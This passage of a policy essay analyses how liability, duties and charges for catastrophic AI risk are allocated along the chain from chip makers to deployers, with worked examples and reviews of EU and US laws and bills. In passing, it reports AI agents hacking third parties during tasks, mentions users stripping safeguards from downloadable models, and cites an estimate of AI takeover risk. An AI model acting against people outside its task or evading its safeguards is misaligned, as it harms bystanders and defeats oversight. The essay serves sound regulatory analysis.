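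This broadly fits the evidence that developers have the most effective measures, but the ratings don't measure control. The study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (whether an actor should take the lead), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how much it contributes to the harm). A chip maker might score high on causal influence, because no model runs without processors, but low on capability. Participants had to combine the three into one number, and the study acknowledges that it didn't ask separately who could act and who should. It also grouped data suppliers with suppliers of computing power.

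The experts agreed most about who was primarily responsible and less about the middle of the scale. According to the study, much of the disagreement is about values. For example, whether infrastructure providers should answer for accidents between several AI systems depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes, and more data would not settle it.

A regulator also can't use the ratings as shares of responsibility. Experts rate each actor separately, so the ratings don't need to add up to a fixed total, and an expert could give all seven actors a 5. Suppose the ratings for one risk were 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, with the developer receiving a 5. Dividing by the total of 24 would give the developer a share of 21%. If the questionnaire had included an eighth actor that also received a 5, the developer's share would fall to 17%, just as adding a reseller can reduce everyone's share of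 the risk. A rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much responsibility as a rating of 2.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes its model's weights, it can no longer read requests, filter answers, withdraw access or correct the copies that others hold. Users can also remove the safeguards built into the model.

The developer's earlier choices then matter much more. In the research assistant's chain, halving the chance of the dangerous capability removes 5 of the 10 units of risk. In a copy without safeguards, the risk is 500 units if everything else stays the same, so halving that chance before publication would remove 250. The reduction is fifty times as large because the copy has no later safeguards that would have prevented some of the same harm.

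Whoever runs a downloaded copy of a model gains the control that the developer gave up, but that person may be the one who wants to cause harm. Other companies can do little to prevent this harm. A cloud provider could suspend a customer who misused the model on its machines, but it generally can't tell which model a customer is running. If the model is small enough to run on the customer's own computer, no cloud provider is involved.

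US export law doesn't fill this gap. In January 2025, BIS introduced export controls on some model weights, but not published ones. That May, it announced that it would not enforce the rule containing them, and Morrison Foerster reports that it formally removed the controls in November 2026. A regulator would therefore have to rely on a charge before release, when the developer's estimate of the risk is least certain.

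### One company in every role

Google designs AI processors, runs data centres, trains models and sells products that use them. If such a company offered the research assistant, it could see everything from the processors to the customers, and could match a suspicious question to a customer's identity without asking another company for confidential information.

Charging this company for control would be simpler too. In the example with four separate measures, a regulator could charge the company for each of the 8 removable units that remained. The company would then take the developer's measure, which costs $3 million and removes 6 units, and pay $2 million for the other 2 units, which its other measures could remove only at a higher cost. That is the best result, and the regulator doesn't have to find out what each measure costs or decide which of several companies goes first.

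When the cloud provider and the developer are separate companies, the provider can compare the developer's reports with its own records of the computing power used. When one company does both jobs, the same management controls the reports and the records, and no independent company remains to check what it does. Heim and colleagues argued that a company should not escape oversight by calling its own use of its data centres internal. Many developers that don't own data centres have close partnerships with companies that do, and a cloud provider may be reluctant to suspend one of its most valuable partners.

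*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* considers a hardware owner harder to monitor, in theory, than a tenant, because the owner controls all the software and can change how jobs run. But the owner can't easily avoid using electricity, and the method that Kimpson and colleagues developed needs only a power meter for the whole facility, which a regulator could install without trusting the owner. The meter would show that the owner was training a large model, but the regulator would still need access to the model or to the owner's test results to find out what the model could do.

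## How current law divides AI risk and how firms shift it

Lawmakers impose duties that AI companies must meet in advance, and liability for harm that has already happened. Either way, they have to choose which companies in the chain are responsible, and those companies can then shift the cost to others through prices and contracts. No government yet charges AI companies for a yearly probability of catastrophe.

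### The European AI Act

As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains, the European Union's AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". The company that sells the research assistant would therefore be a provider under the Act, although it didn't train the model, and the laboratories would be the deployers.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give the companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can do. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of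 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Duties for finished systems depend on their purpose. Systems that score loan applicants are high-risk, as are many medical devices, probably including the dosing app. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep logs. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest, and the second to August 2028.

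The research assistant carries ten times the dosing app's risk but probably isn't on the Act's high-risk list. It might also be exempt as a system built solely for scientific research. The Act would then address the weapon risk mainly through the developer's duties for the underlying model.

A company can also become the provider of someone else's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then loses that status but must supply information and help. *How to Allocate Responsibility Along the AI Value Chain* notes that a routine update or a new dataset might also make a system high-risk, so a company could take on new duties without intending to.

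Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. This test is easy to apply but a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power. By doing so, a company could raise the research assistant's risk from 10 units to 500 and stay far below the threshold.

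The Act most resembles a point-of-control charge among the four answers to double counting, because it gives each company duties over things that company can affect. But it sets no price on the risk that remains after a company has complied. It places no duties on chip makers and cloud providers just for supplying computing power. A company that supplies services or components to a high-risk system, though, must agree in writing with the system's provider on information and technical access, and this could apply to a cloud provider.

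*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would go further. It would keep primary responsibility with the regulated user, such as a bank, but would allocate some responsibility to its suppliers according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after an accident. The revised version applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

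Suppose a fault in the developer's model makes the dosing app recommend a fatal dose. The app's maker is liable as manufacturer of the finished product, and the developer as manufacturer of a defective component. The victim's family can claim the full loss from either company, but only once. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the app's design, for instance because the maker ignored a warning about children's doses. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself.

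Chip makers and cloud providers could also be liable under the directive. A processor is a product, so its maker could be liable if it is faulty. The directive also counts a digital service as a component if a product can't perform one of its functions without it. The dosing app can't work unless someone runs its model, so a court might treat the cloud provider's service as a component. The provider would still be liable only if that service was defective.

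The directive therefore resembles a full count from the victim's side, and split shares once the companies settle among themselves. It also removes the 1985 directive's option for countries to cap a manufacturer's liability for identical defective items at €70 million or more.

The directive has gaps that matter for catastrophes. Individuals can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but a factory that loses business in an AI-run cyberattack can't. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In the research assistant example, victims would have to show that the model or its safeguards were defective. If they could, the attacker's part in the harm would not reduce the companies' liability to them.

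### Bills before the US Congress

The United States has no general federal statute on AI liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that victims may have to prove a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while standards of reasonable care are still forming. Several bills would make such claims easier, mostly by focusing on the developer.

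The most ambitious bill is the SAFE AI Act, which its three sponsors released in draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. These are people or companies outside the chain, such as a company that an AI agent hacks while working for somebody else. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November after alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, including a July incident at the AI company Hugging Face.

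The draft liability rule resembles production-based accounting, with the developer as the producer. But it might not cover the research assistant, because a model that helps a malicious biologist with a weapon has done what its user intended. Whether a court would call that an unintended action depends on the definition in the final text.

The draft also contains controls that apply before any harm occurs. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models, and the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous ones. An earlier announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes civil penalties for violations and a provision letting states adopt stronger protections. Two other bills share the general approach. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would create evaluations without binding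 federal safety standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, both rely on independent organisations for the checks, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

Members of Congress have also proposed bills on AI liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Its criminal penalties come closer to a full count against each company than anything in the other bills, since punishing one company needn't reduce another's punishment. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would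 give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026).

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, divides liability between developers and deployers in more detail. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous defects. It would be liable for such defects even if it had taken all possible care. A deployer would be liable in the same way if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a court would dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was also being sued, was within the court's reach and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the deployer would be liable in its place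 and could later try to recover the money.

A change that only reduces risk doesn't count as a substantial modification, so a deployer can add safeguards without being treated as a developer. A change that the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated doesn't count either, so a developer that publishes a model knowing that people will strip out its safeguards might remain liable for the resulting harm. The rule for shared fault is less clear. It makes both companies "jointly and severally liable", which normally means that each can owe the whole amount, but it limits this liability to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct".

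### State proposals and the treatment of suppliers

The clearest treatment of chip makers and cloud providers is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that US states may choose to adopt. The institute campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The bill would make the largest developers liable, regardless of fault, if their models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause more than $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. It would exempt companies that supply computing power or cloud hosting, as well as deployers and resellers, unless the same managers control them and the developer.

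This resembles nuclear channelling, except that victims could still sue the exempt companies under other laws. If several large developers had trained or adapted the model, a victim could claim the whole loss from any of them, and they would then divide it according to how much each had contributed. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The exemption also protects some who deserve it less, such as a small firm that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model. That firm wouldn't have used enough computing power to count as a large developer, so it would owe nothing under this bill.

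The institute has also drafted a product liability bill. According to its one-page summary (2026), developers, distributors and deployers could each owe a victim the full amount, with shares based on their actual contributions. This is close to the European directive. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would instead limit a developer's liability if the developer had published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report.

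| Rule | Who answers for the harm | Closest answer | Chip makers and cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Each company, for its own duties | Point of control | Only as suppliers to high-risk systems |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers of the product and of defective parts | Full count towards victims, split shares between companies | Possibly, as component makers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer | One end of the chain | Not targets of the liability rule |
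| AI LEAD Act | Developer, with the deployer as backup | One end of the chain | Not named |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Large developers | One end of the chain | Exempt by name |

### When the location of a charge doesn't matter

A law determines who receives the bill, but companies can change who bears the cost. Pass-through is the shifting of a charge to another party through prices or contract terms. Suppose a government charges the developer for the research assistant's risk, and the developer raises its price. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small charge is

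buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The elasticities measure how strongly companies and customers respond to prices. If a 1% price rise leads companies to offer 1.5% more and laboratories to buy 1% less, the laboratories bear 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%, of the charge. They would bear the same share if the government billed them instead.

Developers may still have an incentive to be safe even if they pass the cost on to customers. If they all face similar charges and raise their prices, a developer that makes its model safer pays less than its rivals but can still sell at the market price and keep the difference.

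Companies can also pay one another directly to take safety measures. Suppose again that the developer can halve the assistant's 10 units for $3 million a year, and the deployer can do so for $4 million. If the chip maker alone owes $1 million for each unit, it could pay the developer $3 million to halve them and reduce what it owes by $5 million. In practice, it might offer the cloud provider cheaper processors if the provider gives the developer a discount for safer models.

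To see why the location drops out, let *bᵢ* be what company *i* earns from the business before these costs, *cᵢ*(*eᵢ*) the cost of its safety effort, and *mᵢ* the net payment it receives from the other companies. One company, whichever the law chooses, also pays the expected harm *H* × *p*(*e*). Every payment that one company receives is a payment that another makes, so the *mᵢ* add up to zero. The companies' combined profit is therefore

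*b*₁ + … + *bₙ* − *c*₁(*e*₁) − … − *cₙ*(*eₙ*) − *H* × *p*(*e*)

This expression is the same whichever company pays the charge. If the companies can observe one another's efforts and bargain at little cost, they will choose the efforts that maximize their combined profit, then divide the gain. The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960.

The size of the total charge still matters. If each of the four companies owes the full $10 million, they jointly face $40 million. They would pay the developer to act, which cuts the charges to $20 million, and then pay the deployer too, because its $4 million measure saves them another $10 million. But the deployer's measure reduces the harm by only $2.5 million, so the total cost, including the remaining harm, would be $9.5 million instead of $8 million. Companies that bargain well can therefore correct for a charge placed on the wrong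 company, but not for charging the full amount four times. The case for letting each company carry the full risk is strongest where they can't bargain.

### Caps, indemnities and rules of use

Contracts between AI companies fall short of this ideal. They rarely set a price for a particular safety measure, and mostly limit what each side can recover from the other after something goes wrong.

The standard terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services offered business customers in 2025 capped damages at about what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, with some exceptions. The two developers promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims. In return, customers had to cover certain other claims, including those arising from use that broke the developer's rules, which prohibit help with biological weapons. Large customers can negotiate different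 terms, which usually stay private.

Suppose the research assistant's deployer pays the developer $100 million a year and a catastrophe costs $100 billion. If victims win the whole amount from the deployer, a twelve-month cap limits the deployer's recovery from the developer to $100 million, or 0.1% of the loss. At the catastrophe's yearly probability of one in 10,000, the developer's expected payment to the deployer is $10,000 a year, while the expected harm is $10 million a year.

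Liability caps and indemnities (promises to cover another company's losses) don't bind victims, because victims never signed the contracts. If victims sue the developer, a deployer that promised to indemnify the developer must reimburse it. But a deployer with $200 million in assets can reimburse at most that much, so the developer would still bear almost all of a catastrophic loss, as long as the law lets victims sue the developer.

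Rules of use are different because they can also prevent harm. A developer that prohibits weapons research and requires deployers to check their customers has a reason to cut off deployers that don't. The same rules help the developer blame a deployer after harm occurs.

The Future of Life Institute says in its model bill that large developers "routinely use business-to-business contracts" to pass liability to companies with little ability to test or safeguard the models. The institute is an advocacy group, and the bill cites no survey of contracts. The bill would void any promise by another company to indemnify a large developer for a catastrophe. The AI LEAD Act would prohibit developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that Congress consider joint and several liability and limits on indemnities for powerful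 developers.

Such rules leave the developer exposed to lawsuits but don't stop it from charging more. They can also block useful contracts. A deployer that promised to check its customers would have a reason to do so if it had to pay for the consequences of failing to. Under the model bill, the developer couldn't enforce an indemnity even if the deployer broke that promise, and would have to rely on suspending the deployer's access.

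### Effort that nobody can see

Companies can't pay for safety measures that they can't verify. When errors are frequent and minor, a customer can at least judge its supplier by results. A hospital that counts the dosing app's mistakes would soon notice if the app's maker stopped testing updates.

Catastrophes are too rare to provide this feedback. If the research assistant's risk is 10 units a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.9999¹⁰, or about 99.90%. A safety measure that halves the risk raises that chance to 99.95%. A developer that paid its deployer for the measure would almost certainly see no catastrophe in those ten years, whether or not the deployer had carried it out.

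Courts may find it easier to establish that something went wrong. Law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios, argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software. The AI LEAD Act would allow a similar inference if an accident was of a kind that product defects ordinarily cause. But a weapon made with the research assistant's help would show only that the safeguards had failed somewhere in the chain, which wouldn't help the companies set each other's payments in advance.

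Better records would help with both problems. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that developers' current secrecy leaves all parties worse off. Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI agents to identifiable people or companies and checking each agent's actions against legal rules as it works. They warn that without infrastructure of this kind, strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all, because the companies would have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They are arguing for their own design, and they say it still needs testing in practice. External safety audits are a simpler remedy, and Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors.

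### Unequal bargaining power

According to the bargaining argument, a powerful company takes more of the money but has no reason to choose the wrong level of safety, because it can also take the gains from better safety. For example, a developer that could dictate terms would still want its deployer to carry out a $0.5 million safety check that saved the two companies a combined $1.2 million.

Bargaining power matters more when a party lacks information about the risk. A developer that sells to thousands of customers on standard terms won't negotiate separate safety work with each one. A small deployer can't insist on seeing the developer's test results, so it may accept a risk it doesn't understand at a price that doesn't reflect that risk.

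More troubling, both companies may benefit from shifting the risk to the one with fewer assets. Suppose a law makes only deployers liable. A developer with $50 billion in assets could sell the research assistant directly, or let a small company with $200 million sell it. The developer's expected liability as the seller would be $50 billion × 0.0001, or $5 million a year, while the small company's would be $20,000. The two companies can share the saving of nearly $5 million, so the small company may sign willingly. The saving comes at the expense of the victims, who aren't party to the contract.

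### Harm larger than any company's assets

Insolvency weakens liability even when no company deliberately arranges it. A company with assets *A* that causes a larger harm *H* pays only *A*. Even if the law makes it liable for the whole harm, it has the same incentive as if it were liable for only a share of *A* ÷ *H*.

The developer's $3 million measure lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 5 in 100,000. Because the developer has $50 billion in assets, the measure saves it only $2.5 million a year in expected payments, so it doesn't take the measure. It would need at least $60 billion in assets to break even. A deployer with $200 million in assets would save only $10,000 from the same reduction. Larger catastrophes make the problem worse. A million deaths amount to $10 trillion at $10 million per life, which is roughly in line with the figures American agencies use.

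Insolvency also makes it matter which company is liable. If only the small deployer is liable, the whole chain has $200 million at stake, however well the companies bargain. If the chip maker and the cloud provider are liable too, their assets are also at stake, and they might pay the developer to reduce the risk. This is a reason to make large suppliers liable even when they can do little about the risk themselves. A model bill that exempts them may exempt the richest companies in the chain. However, a liable chip maker would have to supervise thousands of distant customers and might refuse to supply the small ones.

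Companies can reduce their exposure to liability by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. To prevent this, the Future of Life Institute's bill would extend liability to any company that manages a developer's training, testing or releases from day to day. The bill exempts passive investors, so a parent company that stayed out of day-to-day management might still avoid liability.

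### Charges before the event

A yearly charge avoids much of this problem because a company pays it while it is still solvent. At $1 million per unit, the developer owes $10 million a year and saves $5 million by halving the risk, whatever its assets. Compulsory insurance also avoids part of the problem. If the developer insures the first $20 billion of harm and has $50 billion of its own at stake beyond that, halving the risk saves it $1 million in premiums and $2.5 million in expected payments. That $3.5 million is enough to justify the measure if the insurer notices the lower risk and reduces the premium.

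A regulator that acts before an accident has to estimate the risk, whereas a court can count the deaths afterward. If the regulator estimated that the research assistant carried 5 units of risk instead of 10, it would charge the developer $5 million, and halving the risk would save the developer only $2.5 million. The developer would then not take the measure, just as it would not under liability alone.

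ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for research into combining approaches to liability. Combining a yearly charge with liability also creates double counting within a single company's account. If the developer pays $10 million a year for the full risk and can also lose $50 billion in court, its expected cost is $15 million a year for an expected harm of $10 million a year.

The regulator can correct for this by charging only for the harm that the company couldn't pay for. The developer couldn't pay for $50 billion of the $100 billion, so its charge falls to $5 million a year. Halving the risk then saves it $2.5 million in charges and $2.5 million in expected liability, which equals society's gain of $5 million. If the law instead made the small deployer responsible, the deployer's charge for the same system would be $9.98 million a year, almost twice the developer's, because its assets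 would cover so little of the harm. It might have to close as a result.

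## When the total has to add up

Defenders and critics of double counting often disagree because they want to use the number for different things. Even the World Resources Institute, which defends the overlap in emissions reports, accepts that whether double counting matters "depends on how the information is used".

The research assistant's 10 units of risk have at least four possible uses.

| Use | Figure needed | Effect if all four companies report 10 units |
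|---|---|---|
| Compare the total with a ceiling | Each risk once | Wrong if the regulator adds the reports |
| Decide whether one system may run | The system's whole risk | Harmless, because nobody adds the reports |
| Set a charge | What each company saves by reducing the risk | Right incentive, but high bills |
| Guide a company's own safety work | Every risk the company can affect | Useful |

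### Comparing the total with a ceiling

Suppose a country accepts a total of 10 units of catastrophic risk from all AI systems, and only the research assistant carries any. Its 10 units just meet the limit, but a regulator that added up the four reports would count 40 and shut it down.

The opposite error is to give each company its own budget of 10 units. This works as long as all four companies report the same risk. But suppose they stop working together and each builds a separate system that carries 10 units of risk. Each company still reports 10 units and stays within its budget, even though the total is now about 40.

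The reports are identical in both cases. If each report *rᵢ* is correct, the chance *R* of at least one catastrophe can lie anywhere in this range:

largest *rᵢ* ≤ *R* ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *rₙ*

Four reports of 10 units are therefore compatible with any total from 10 to 40. To narrow the range, the regulator has to know which reports describe the same event.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives 1% existential risk per month as an example of a limit per company. The group derived this limit from a total. It assumed that regulation could cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, and that three companies would share the remaining risk. It also assumed that the most dangerous period would last 18 months at full speed.

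If the monthly risks from every company add up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Three companies at 1% a month for 18 months give *H* = 0.54 and a probability of 42%. With six companies, *H* is 1.08 and the probability is 66%, although each company stays within the same limit. A chip maker that supplied three developers at 1% a month would report about 3% a month under a full count, and would break the limit even if none of its customers did.

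Another weakness of monthly limits is that they don't directly limit the total risk over a longer period. Gan (2026) demonstrates this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* with a model of one developer, in which the risk ceiling is about 4.9% a month. If the risk stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 77%. Under one of the simulated policies it is only 8%, because the actual risk is usually below the ceiling. Gan points out that a budget for the whole period would limit the total directly.

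### Permission for a single system

Now suppose the regulator allows any system that carries no more than 12 units of risk. All four companies report 10 units for the research assistant. The regulator compares each report with the limit separately instead of adding them together, so the extra reports do no harm. They may even help, because if the developer reports 10 and the deployer reports 30, the regulator knows it should investigate.

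Splitting the risk among companies is more dangerous here. If a system carries 40 units of risk and each of four companies reports a quarter, every report shows 10. A regulator that compared each report with the limit separately would approve a system with more than three times the permitted risk.

The limit has to apply to each system, not to each company. The chip maker that supplies five chains reports 42 units, so a limit of 12 per company would stop it from trading even though every system it supplies is acceptable. However, a limit per system doesn't control how many systems there are, so a country that also wants a ceiling on total risk still has to add up the risk from all of them.

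### Charges compared with ceilings

A company's incentive to reduce risk depends on how much the reduction would lower its bill, which can't be determined from the size of the bill alone. Suppose the developer has halved the assistant's risk to 5 units, each charged at $1 million. Under equal shares, each of the four companies would owe $1.25 million. They would owe the same amount if each were charged in full and given a fixed rebate of $3.75 million. Under both rules, the bills add up to the expected harm of $5 million. But halving the risk would have saved the developer $1.25 million under equal shares and $5 million under full charges, so only full charges would have made its $3 million measure worth taking. An auditor who checked only whether the bills added up would miss this difference.

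A regulator that charges for each unit of risk needs an estimate for each system but doesn't need the national total. If the regulator caps total risk instead, an error in the total can determine which systems are allowed to run.

Economists call the choice between a charge and a ceiling "prices versus quantities", after a 1974 paper by Martin Weitzman. Gan applies the same reasoning to rules for AI developers. A ceiling fixes the risk but leaves the length of the delay uncertain, while a rule on how a developer divides its computing power fixes the delay but leaves the risk uncertain.

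Suppose the regulator doesn't know whether halving the assistant's risk would cost the developer $3 million or $7 million. Under a full charge of $1 million per unit, the developer cuts the risk from 10 units to 5 if that costs $3 million, but pays the charge and leaves the risk at 10 if it costs $7 million. A ceiling of 5 units halves the risk in both cases, but if the cost is $7 million, the developer spends that much to prevent $5 million of expected harm.

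The charge does better in this example because every unit causes the same expected harm. A ceiling makes more sense if people would not accept a total above some level at any price, in which case someone has to know the total.

Tradable permits, which Christoph proposes for computing power, combine a ceiling with a price. If they covered units of risk, they could cause both counting errors. Suppose the government issues 10 permits, and each of the four companies behind the assistant needs 10. They need 40 in total, so the assistant can't run. If the government issues 40 permits so the assistant can run, four unconnected companies could use them to create 40 units of actual risk. Requiring one set of permits per system would avoid both problems, whichever company had to buy them.

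### A company's own safety work

A developer that wants to know where its safety work would do the most good should look at every risk its model contributes to, including those its customers and suppliers also count.

Critics of scope 3 doubt that it serves even this purpose well. The GHG Institute assesses scope 3 against each goal the GHG Protocol sets for it, and finds that an inventory can be a useful first step towards locating large sources of emissions but is a poor basis for setting targets, tracking progress or informing the public. *Scope 3*, a policy review from a Washington consultancy, also considers the system poorly suited to getting companies to cut emissions.

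Their objections go beyond double counting. Many companies estimate suppliers' emissions by multiplying what they spend by the economy's average emissions per unit of spending. A company that switches to a cleaner supplier at the same price therefore reports the same emissions, and can lower its figure only by spending less. A deployer that estimated a model's risk from its price would make a similar mistake, since the model would appear safer whenever the developer offered a discount.

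Even an accurate total may be a poor measure of a company's own efforts, because many other things affect it. A deployer's total may rise even as it improves its checks, if the developer releases a more dangerous model. In a survey that the GHG Institute cites, 67% of companies said a lack of confidence that they could cut scope 3 emissions was an obstacle to setting targets.

The institute proposes two kinds of account. The first would assign a limited set of emissions to products, ideally so that the figures can be added up. The second would record what a company's own interventions had achieved. For AI, the developer might record 10 units for the research assistant in the first account and the 5 units that its measure would remove in the second. The second kind could still count some reductions twice if the developer and the deployer both acted.

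Investors sometimes use overlapping figures deliberately. *Implied Temperature Rise Methodology* (2026), by the investment ratings company MSCI, compares companies' projected emissions with carbon budgets and adds up all three scopes of emissions for every company in a portfolio. MSCI does not consider the overlap a serious problem because the rating measures whether emissions are falling fast enough rather than the total tonnes emitted.

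That defence works best when the overlap is even. Suppose two AI systems each have a target of 10 units, and one carries 15 while the other carries 5. Together they meet their combined target of 20. If four companies report each system, the reported total is 80 against a target of 80, so the portfolio still appears to be on target. If four companies report the first system and only one reports the second, the reported total is 65 against a target of 50, and the portfolio appears to be 30% over. MSCI acknowledges that the amount of double counting may differ greatly between companies.

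### A register without duplicates

One set of reports could serve all four uses if every company reported in full and labelled each risk with a shared identifier. The regulator could then remove the duplicates before calculating a total.

Accountants do something similar for corporate groups. Suppose a chip maker sells $50 million of processors to a cloud provider, which sells $80 million of computing power to outsiders. If they are separate companies, their sales add up to $130 million. If they belong to the same group, the group's accountants leave out the internal sale and report $80 million, but each subsidiary still keeps its own books.

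The next table shows part of such a register, for the case where the research assistant and the dosing app use the same chip maker, cloud provider and developer.

| Scenario | Chip maker | Cloud provider | Developer | Assistant's deployer | App's maker | Regulator counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, safeguards fail by themselves | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | – | 8 |
| Weapon, attack on processors disables safeguards | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
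| Fatal fault in dosing app | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The companies' totals add up to 44 units, but the regulator compares 11 with the ceiling. It uses the 10 units in the first two rows to decide whether the assistant may run. The developer uses its own column to plan its safety work. The regulator would need one more entry for each company to set charges, showing how much of each risk that company could remove.

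Companies would have to attach the identifiers when they file their reports. MSCI says the way the GHG Protocol is set up makes it impossible today to remove the double counting precisely from scope 3 data. For AI, the deployer could open an entry for its product and pass the identifier to the developer, which would pass it to the cloud provider and the chip maker. If the identifiers were plain numbers, suppliers would not have to learn what each product did, but the chip maker would then have to rely on someone else's risk estimate.

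The register would also need a standard list of scenarios. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes something close to this for comparing developers. It would define representative scenarios for each kind of misuse, separate the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen without it, and estimate the added harm from indicators such as benchmark scores. Without a shared rule for which harm to count, one company might include attacks that would have happened anyway and another might leave them out, so their figures for the same scenario would differ.

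Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act already provide a possible definition. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, both cover risks that contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

The reporting period also matters. Gillenwater objects that some scope 3 categories put many years of emissions into a single year's report, and would assign emissions to the years in which they occur. If a developer expected its model to stay in use for five years and reported all of that risk at release, it would enter about 50 units, while the deployer would enter 10 for one year of the same scenario.

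### Deciding which risks are the same

Some duplicates would be hard to recognise. *Whose Risks Count?* dealt with a similar problem when combining three databases of AI incidents. It grouped records with similar wording and dates, then used a language model to judge which ones described the same incident. The model was instructed to keep records apart when in doubt, because losing an incident to a wrong match is worse than leaving a duplicate.

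The same rule would suit a risk register. A missed match makes the total too high and might keep a useful system off the market. A wrong match makes the total too low, so the country might exceed its ceiling without knowing it. Companies would often prefer the wrong match because it would leave more of the budget for their own products. The regulator should therefore require evidence before it merges two entries.

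Two risks can also overlap. Suppose two deployers sell rival research assistants, each with 10 units of risk, and 4 of those units come from attackers who would succeed with either product. The actual total is 16, but the regulator would get 10 by merging the entries and 20 by adding them. It could create a separate entry for the shared 4 units, as it does for the attack on the processors, but it would first have to estimate how many attackers would try both products.

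Some risks might come from interactions that no company's entry covers. *CENTRY* requires the budget to include any amount by which the whole system's risk exceeds the sum of its components' risks. A regulator could apply this by holding back part of its ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 units, it might approve systems with a combined risk of 80 and keep 20 for interactions nobody had found.

### Different estimates of the same risk

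A register would fail most often when companies agreed they were describing the same scenario but disagreed about its probability. Accountants can cancel an internal sale because the buyer and seller recorded the same price. Estimates of catastrophic risk are much less precise. The experts' combined judgements in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* matched those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten.

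Suppose the four companies estimate the assistant's risk at 2, 5, 10 and 40 units, and the limit for one system is 12. The assistant fails if the estimates are combined using the average, which is 14.25, but passes on the same evidence if they are combined using the median, which is 7.5.

Each formula would also encourage a different kind of misreporting. If the regulator took the average, any company could lower the result by reporting less. If all four companies believed the risk was 10 units and one of them reported 2, the average would fall to 8. If the regulator took the highest report, no single company could lower the result, but one company could get the product blocked by exaggerating. A chip maker with many other customers might be willing to do this to a deployer that was suing it.

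The AI Futures Project would have several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate each company's risk for a given period. The government would then take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The companies' own figures would not enter the calculation. But the group expects companies to press the assessors for favourable results, and warns that a government could abuse such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

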